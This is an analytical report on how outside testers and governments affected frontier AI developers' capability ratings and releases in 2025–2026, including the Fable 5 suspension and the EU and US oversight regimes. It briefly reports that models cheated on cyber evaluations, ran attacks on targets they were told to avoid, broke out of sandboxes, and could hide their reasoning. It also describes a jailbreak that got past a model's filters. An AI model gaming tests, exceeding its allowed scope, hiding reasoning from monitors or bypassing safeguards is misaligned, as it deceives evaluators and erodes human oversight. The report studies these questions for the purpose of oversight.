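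Cheating by models can also distort capability scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a shortcut may earn credit without having the skill the task is supposed to test. On one of its public benchmarks, OpenAI guards against such inflated scores by using a second AI model to check that each successful attack exploited the intended flaw. Larger token budgets address the opposite problem of scores that are too low.

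### What the cyber ranges leave out

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders and lacks many of the usual security tools. The model is not penalized for setting off alerts, so it can keep trying approaches that defenders would notice. The model also starts inside the network, while a real attacker would first have to get in. For these reasons, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

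Irregular's results suggest that these omissions matter. Astra's score for evasion (getting past defences unnoticed) was almost identical to Sol's, although Astra improved at nearly everything else. A model does not need this skill on a range that nobody is monitoring. Astra might therefore do far better than Sol on The Last Ones but only slightly better against a company that monitors its network closely. Sol's failure to finish the range with anti-virus software on every machine also suggests that defences make a difference.

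Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular have partly filled the gap by testing models on real software. But breaking into one hardened program is only part of an attack on an organisation, whose staff may notice the intrusion and shut it down. AISI said in April 2026 that it would build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

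## Did outside findings come before or after developers raised their assessments?

Most of the published outside results came after developers raised their danger ratings in 2025 and 2026. That order proves little, because testers often report to a developer weeks before they publish. No public record shows an outside finding about biological or cyber ability that reached a developer before it raised a rating, went beyond the developer's own evidence, and changed the rating, but some of the records that could show this are private.

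### Four tests of influence

Suppose a company raises a model's rating, and an outside tester has also found the model dangerous. Four questions help to show whether the tester influenced the company:

- Did the outside finding reach the company before it decided?
- Did the company cite the finding as a reason?
- Did the outsider find more danger than the company had found itself?
- Would the company's own evidence have been too weak to justify the higher rating?

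An outside finding that arrived after a company decided to raise its assessment cannot have influenced that decision, but arriving earlier doesn't prove influence. Whether the company cites the finding is also weak evidence, since it may mention a tester to reassure readers or leave out a decisive report because it is confidential. Influence is more likely if the outsider found something the company had missed, because a company learns little from a score it already has. But an outside result that only matches the company's own tests could still persuade a company that was undecided after running them.

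Showing that an outside finding changed a company's rating requires knowing how the company would have rated its model without it. Companies could show this by recording a provisional rating before they open an outside report, then later publishing the provisional and final ratings with their dates.

If a company raises a rating as a precaution whenever it cannot rule out a danger, its own tests will usually leave enough doubt to justify the increase. Even an excellent outside test would therefore seldom be necessary for a higher rating, though it would matter more when the company wanted to keep the rating low.

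### When testers report and when they publish

Public dates can make outside findings seem to reach a developer later than they did. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 18 days after receiving the preliminary findings. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, 15 days after the release.

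SecureBio's private report came before OpenAI's danger rating and led to a change in a safeguard, but it did not affect the rating. SecureBio had tested a variant with the biological content filters off, and it rarely refused to help someone get past the checks that DNA suppliers run. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness affected only one layer of protection. SecureBio found no distinct step up in biological ability, and OpenAI rated the model High, as it had rated GPT-6 Astra.

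The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran its simulated attacks on out-of-scope targets during that period. AISI published the results on 28 September. On launch day, OpenAI's system card included other AISI results, which concerned how well Astra can conceal its reasoning. For example, AISI estimated that Astra can solve 30.9-minute maths problems half the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore had findings from AISI by the launch, but these did not address whether Astra met the definition of Critical.

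Outside testers usually work under confidential contracts, so they can rarely publish anything about a model before its developer announces it. The public order of events would therefore look the same whether or not a private report had changed the developer's rating.

### The biology ratings of 2025

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require them. Deloitte helped produce the evidence by grading the plans in Anthropic's written trial. But Anthropic ran the trial and set the threshold, and Deloitte did not offer a competing estimate of the danger.

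About a month earlier, SecureBio had reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists. That result did not measure what Opus 4 could do, though it may have made Anthropic warier of models from that generation. The American and British government institutes tested the filters on Opus 4 before release, but in its account of that work, Anthropic does not credit them with a finding about the model's biological ability.

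On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, three months after placing o3 just below that level. It acted on the possibility, rather than proof, that the model could give dangerous help. Two outside sources came early enough to have influenced the decision. SecureBio's result for o3 had been public since April, and Stein-Perlman had argued in June that OpenAI's evidence did not support the lower rating.

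There are good reasons to doubt that either was necessary. OpenAI had already run SecureBio's virology questions on o3 itself, in an easier format, so it knew the model did well. In April, it had also described its models as "on the cusp" of High. By May, AISI was attacking the biological safeguards meant for ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that OpenAI was preparing for a High rating at least two months before it announced one.

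SecureBio contributed the virology questions that OpenAI used. A developer that runs an outsider's test on its own model relies on outside expertise, even if the outsider's own result comes too late to change the developer's assessment. This influence is hard to date, and it affects what the developer measures more directly than what it concludes.

### The first High rating for cyberattack

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

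An outside warning was public a few weeks before OpenAI raised its assessment, which is rare among these cases. AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* highlighted that in 2025 a model completed a cyber task that could require up to ten years of experience, the first time a model had done so.

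The AISI report was probably of limited value to OpenAI. AISI had pooled results across companies without naming the models, so OpenAI could not use the report to predict how its next model would perform. Completing one expert task is also well short of automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, which is one way a model can qualify as High.

AISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with ten runs at up to 10 million tokens and five at up to 100 million. It included the results as a comparison in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. AISI does not date the runs, so OpenAI may have seen the results before it chose the rating, or AISI may have produced them after the launch.

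### Claude Mythos Preview

Because Anthropic's chemical and biological (CB) thresholds do not cover cyberattacks, the closest the company came to raising its assessment of Mythos Preview was deciding to withhold the model from general release.

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. This was its first such review before widespread internal use, and it arranged the review because early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. It announced the model on 7 April. It said it limited the release because "in our testing" the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

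Outside groups, including government organisations, had also tested the model for cyber and other risks. Anthropic wrote that it had "incorporated" their results into its overall risk assessment. It did not say what those results had changed, or whether it had them when it chose the limited release. AISI published its findings only after the announcement.

Anthropic had watched a model break into major operating systems, which was probably enough to show that the model was dangerous without a test on a simulated network. AISI's results supported Anthropic's decision and gave outsiders a reason to believe the company, which many had been unwilling to do on its word alone. But the results did not reveal a greater danger than Anthropic had announced.

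### GPT-6 Astra becomes Critical

OpenAI raised its assessment of Astra in two steps. On 7 August 2026 it could not rule out the Critical level, citing its own evaluations and "expert assessments". OpenAI has not identified the experts, but if they were outsiders, they may have influenced the warning.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. It said it based this on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests, including Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and attributed the conclusion to "our investigation". OpenAI named no outside tester of Astra's cyber ability in the announcement, but it did use some outside tools, since its benchmarks included public as well as private ones.

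Irregular's test results appeared in the system card two days later, next to OpenAI's own expert-led work. They supported a Critical rating less clearly than OpenAI's evidence did, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only Irregular's results could reasonably have left Astra at High, which suggests that Irregular's tests did not drive the change.

A different kind of outside finding may have mattered more. Help Net Security notes that Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI imposed strict controls on its training and testing after the incident, and says it determined "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. Astra had no part in the break-in, so the incident gave no direct evidence of what that model could do, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to wait for proof. OpenAI cites the incident as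 a reason for stronger controls, not for the rating.

AISI's report came out on 28 September, 27 days after the rating, so its publication cannot have prompted the rating. OpenAI could have seen the results earlier, but they concerned the model's behaviour, not whether it can defeat hardened systems.

### Revisions after October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both Critical for cyberattack and High for biology. The Critical rating was new for the lighter line, as OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol only High for cyberattack in September. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber also received a Critical rating in November.

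An internal test largely explains the change for Sol. OpenAI measured how often its models could turn recently disclosed browser flaws into attacks that ran code of the model's choosing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already designated Critical, succeeded in only 31.5%, so OpenAI would have found it hard to give Sol a lower rating.

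Outside evidence was again more mixed. Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model defeated a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

OpenAI also raised its assessment for AI self-improvement, the ability to contribute to AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first publicly released model to reach High in this area. He thought neither GPT-6.2 model deserved a Critical rating for biology, but he was not certain.

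On 1 December AISI published the outside result that best supports the Critical cyber rating. It had built a new simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the systems in the company's research division, but not how to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

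AISI's result comes close to one of OpenAI's two routes to Critical, which is carrying out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets. The result added something new because OpenAI's own published evidence had mostly concerned the other route, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened software.

However, it does not fully satisfy the definition. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, so AISI did not test the whole attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off one of Windows' standard protections, and nobody was there to respond to the intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

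For GPT-6 Astra, this confirmation came three months after OpenAI's rating. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it came two weeks after release, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version. AISI had also shared the findings with the British prime minister before publishing them. It is not public whether OpenAI had the findings before it settled the rating.

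### Verdicts that did not move

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026 and reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Anthropic therefore used somewhat different thresholds for its June and September verdicts. The practical difference may be small, but it makes the unchanged verdict weaker evidence that the danger stayed the same. Anthropic held its September verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

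The verdict did not change in November with Mythos 5.2 either, although one measure of the model's help rose sharply. Anthropic had teams work on two research scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, almost 80% more than the 8.4 days estimated for Opus 5.5. However, no report for any model had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still made frequent errors of judgement.

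Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. He also asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without an answer, an outside tester could find twice the saving and still not know whether that contradicted the verdict.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but it mentions their work in connection with unsafe behaviour rather than biological ability. The outsiders who have publicly examined the recent CB-2 verdicts mostly agree with Anthropic, so these cases do not show whether Anthropic would change a verdict if an outsider disagreed.

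In a roughly comparable dispute, about AI research, an outside estimate came first and the developer did not raise its assessment. Mowshowitz reports that, days before the Mythos 5.2 card came out, METR publicly estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating such research, and Mowshowitz strongly objected. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two close in ability.

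### The cases side by side

The last column shows whether the developer needed the outside finding to have enough evidence for a higher rating. "Unknown" means the public record is not enough to tell.

| Developer's decision | Did an outside finding come first? | Did the developer cite it as a reason? | Was it higher than the developer's own? | Was it needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: ASL-3, May 2025 | Unknown for Opus 4; yes for o3 | Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial | Unknown | Probably not |
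| ChatGPT Agent: High in biology, July 2025 | Unknown for the agent; yes for o3 | The stated reason was precaution | Unknown | Probably not |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cyber, February 2026 | Unknown for this model; yes for earlier ones | The stated reason was precaution | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview: release withheld, April 2026 | Unknown; outsiders tested it before the announcement | For overall risk, but not for the release decision | No sign of it | Probably not |
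| GPT-6 Astra: Critical not ruled out, 7 August 2026 | Unknown | Unspecified "expert assessments" | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra: Critical, 1 September 2026 | Unknown | Not in the announcement; Irregular appears in the later card | No | Probably not |
| GPT-6.2 Sol: Critical, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it | Probably not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: still High in biology, November 2026 | Yes, 18 days before release | Unknown | No step up found | No change to explain |
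| Claude Mythos 5: below CB-2, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No change to explain |
| Claude Opus 5.5: below CB-2, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No change to explain |

### Did outsiders drive the revisions?

The timing of public warnings gives some support for the view that outsiders drove the revisions. SecureBio's result for o3 came before both biology decisions of 2025, and AISI's report on expert-level cyber tasks came before OpenAI's first High cyber rating. Testers also had private access to several models before release, and Anthropic says it used what they found. Even a company's own evidence may owe a good deal to outsiders, because they help decide what developers measure. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to define the obstacles that its Critical biology tests should cover.

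The revision with the clearest outside cause concerned misaligned behaviour, not uplift. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. Those disclosures included evidence that Anthropic had overlooked until the Hugging Face break-in, an accident at a rival, prompted it to review old test runs. Anthropic found this evidence in its own records, so the revision was not a correction by an outside tester.

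Outside findings were often published after developers raised their assessments, but testers usually have to keep quiet until launch, so the publication dates are poor evidence of when testers reached their findings or when developers learned of them. AISI published its Mythos Preview results after Anthropic's announcement, and its test of Astra against a hardened network three months after OpenAI's Critical rating. Good tests are also slow to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A developer that waited for such a test before raising a rating would leave a dangerous model under weaker safeguards in the meantime.

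In cybersecurity, the simplest explanation is that developers and outside testers both raised their assessments because the models improved. Astra was so much stronger than Sol that OpenAI's and Irregular's tests both showed a large gain. The progress surprised AISI, which was supposed to detect it but had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The biology results from late 2026 fit the same explanation, since SecureBio found no step up in GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI did not change its rating.

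This explanation works less well for biology in 2025. ChatGPT Agent was more capable than o3 because it could operate a computer, but OpenAI had also become more willing to choose the higher rating when in doubt. Within a few months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had made similar moves. Stronger models may account for much of this, but so may outside criticism, competitors' decisions, or the safeguards the companies now had ready, which made a higher rating easier to adopt. If outsiders did change a danger rating in these two years, they most likely did so in biology in 2025, by making companies less willing to choose the lower rating when unsure rather than by finding an ability the companies had missed.

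## Can an outside finding change a release?

In June 2026 an outside finding led Anthropic to withdraw a released model, but only because a government acted on it. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, citing national security. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and restored it on 1 July with an extra filter. The dispute was about whether the safeguards kept the underlying model's abilities out of reach. Nobody in the dispute claimed that Anthropic had underestimated those abilities.

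### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against cyber misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

Outsiders had already tested Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had approved the release after testing the model.

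The finding that mattered came from Amazon, a business partner that invests heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Amazon would not discuss the details and said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

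Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

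### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so most of what is known about its case comes from a letter that Reuters saw and from officials who spoke anonymously. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. If that is right, a weakness in Fable 5's filters is more serious than the same weakness in a less capable model's filters.

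Officials were also unhappy with Anthropic's response. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models that the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

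This is a sensible test of how much the bypass added. If an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model that is already public, the bypass gave them no uplift. But the test covers only the examples in the report, so it cannot show that the same technique would have failed on a harder task that only a Mythos-class model could do. Anthropic says the technique unlocked one borderline kind of behaviour and no abilities unique to Mythos. Outsiders cannot check this without the report and access to the model.

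How Anthropic sets its filters helps explain why it was so relaxed. It sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets around a filter may therefore reach only material inside that margin. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor bypass of this kind. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful bypasses, which unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and from universal jailbreaks.

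Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that defenders need AI models to provide this kind of help. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she is one of the few people outside the dispute known to have seen the evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

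Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This history makes it harder to read the order as a purely technical judgement about the bypass, though it does not show that the order was retaliation.

### What it took to bring Fable 5 back

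On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests from ordinary users more often.

Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published that assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order, which makes the original finding look less alarming.

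A better filter was one of several conditions. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

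Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. With help from Anthropic's technical staff, the partners can run their own capability evaluations and test the safeguards before a broad release. These promises cover more than the bypass that started the dispute, and they could give the government evidence for challenging a future danger rating. But Anthropic did not say what it would do if the government's evaluators disagreed with it.

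The government's legal basis was also open to challenge. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so the episode does not show that a court would have upheld them.

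Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak is scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

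A shared scale would let an outside tester argue that a finding is serious in terms the developer already accepts. It would not settle who does the scoring. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The scale also covers only safeguards, and the industry has no comparable procedure for an outsider who thinks a developer has wrongly placed a model below a capability threshold.

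### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

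OpenAI had already settled its danger ratings for the flagship version, Sol, and published them that day in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The company said outside testers had looked for gaps in the safeguards, and that it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It planned to keep testing during the preview.

CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither side has said publicly what CAISI tested in those two weeks, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The danger ratings did not change. CAISI may have confirmed them, or it may have concentrated on the safeguards and not examined the ratings.

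The government delayed a release without any public finding that the developer was wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he didn't like the government "picking the customers", as CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also argued that a delay would harm security, because early access would help defenders more than attackers, at least for a time. It had found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

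Officials disagreed about whether OpenAI had needed permission. Axios' source said that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

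A company that has just seen the government shut off a rival's best model may not feel free to refuse its requests. One person familiar with the Fable 5 episode described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate and called the preview the strongest path to broader availability, but it also said government control of access should not become the long-term default.

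### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

Under voluntary agreements with developers, the government institutes CAISI and UK AISI test models' capabilities. An adverse finding has no set consequence, and neither institute can order a developer to revise a danger rating or postpone a launch. NIST says only that the American agreements drive "voluntary product improvements".

A second American arrangement, the classified cyber test in the June executive order, lets the government judge a model's cyber ability itself instead of accepting the developer's verdict. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the test also sets the threshold at which the voluntary framework covers a model, so biological ability doesn't affect whether a model is covered.

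Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal to release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after the president signed that order, so the voluntary framework did not stop the government from using a different power. Those controls do not depend on an outside assessment or give outsiders a right to have their findings heard. Amazon's finding reached the White House because Amazon could call senior officials on a Thursday night.

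### What European law adds

The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside check of a developer's verdict on its model's capabilities. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The safety chapter requires signatories to assess risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

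Signatories promise to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test their most capable models for these risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

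The first exception could matter a lot, because a developer that cleared a model by comparing it with another, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, might avoid a new outside test when it most needed one.

Under the code, an adverse finding does not automatically block a release. The developer has to take it into account and include any available outside reports in the documents it sends to the EU's AI Office. It also promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself.

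The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send it a formal alert about a model, so outside findings have a defined route to a regulator. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

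These powers took effect too late to be used in the Fable 5 dispute. In a similar case today, the Commission could arrange its own test of whether a bypass exposed dangerous abilities and examine the developer's conclusion about the model's capabilities at the same time. A finding by SecureBio or Irregular would not bind the Commission, but it could help persuade it to investigate.

### State laws and company pledges

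American states have been working on audits and independent verification, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its own safety policy, but it will usually come too late to affect a particular launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about four months in 2026, so an auditor who found a mistake in the first model's rating might report it after the other two had come out.

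Other states have favoured independent verification organisations, which are publicly accredited private bodies that check AI companies. *Five Things* reported in July 2026 that Connecticut and Virginia had passed bills related to the idea. Its supporters want to separate technical verification from political decisions, a separation that would have appealed to both sides of the Fable 5 dispute.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models. Certification would be voluntary and would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm. A developer that lost certification would lose that protection but could still release its model, so the penalty for an adverse finding would be mainly financial. Certifiers could assess a model's biological and cyber capabilities if their standards covered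 them.

The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That would address the worry that developers can choose a less careful assessor, but it would not require them to commission an audit or act on the result.

The companies have also made promises of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's first assessments of this kind began in November. They do not directly test its conclusions about biological or cyber ability, but evaluators working inside the company are better placed than visitors to notice when its own evidence does not support a conclusion.

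Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. An auditor who thought a model exceeded a capability threshold could tell the company's board, but could not use the accord to stop the release.
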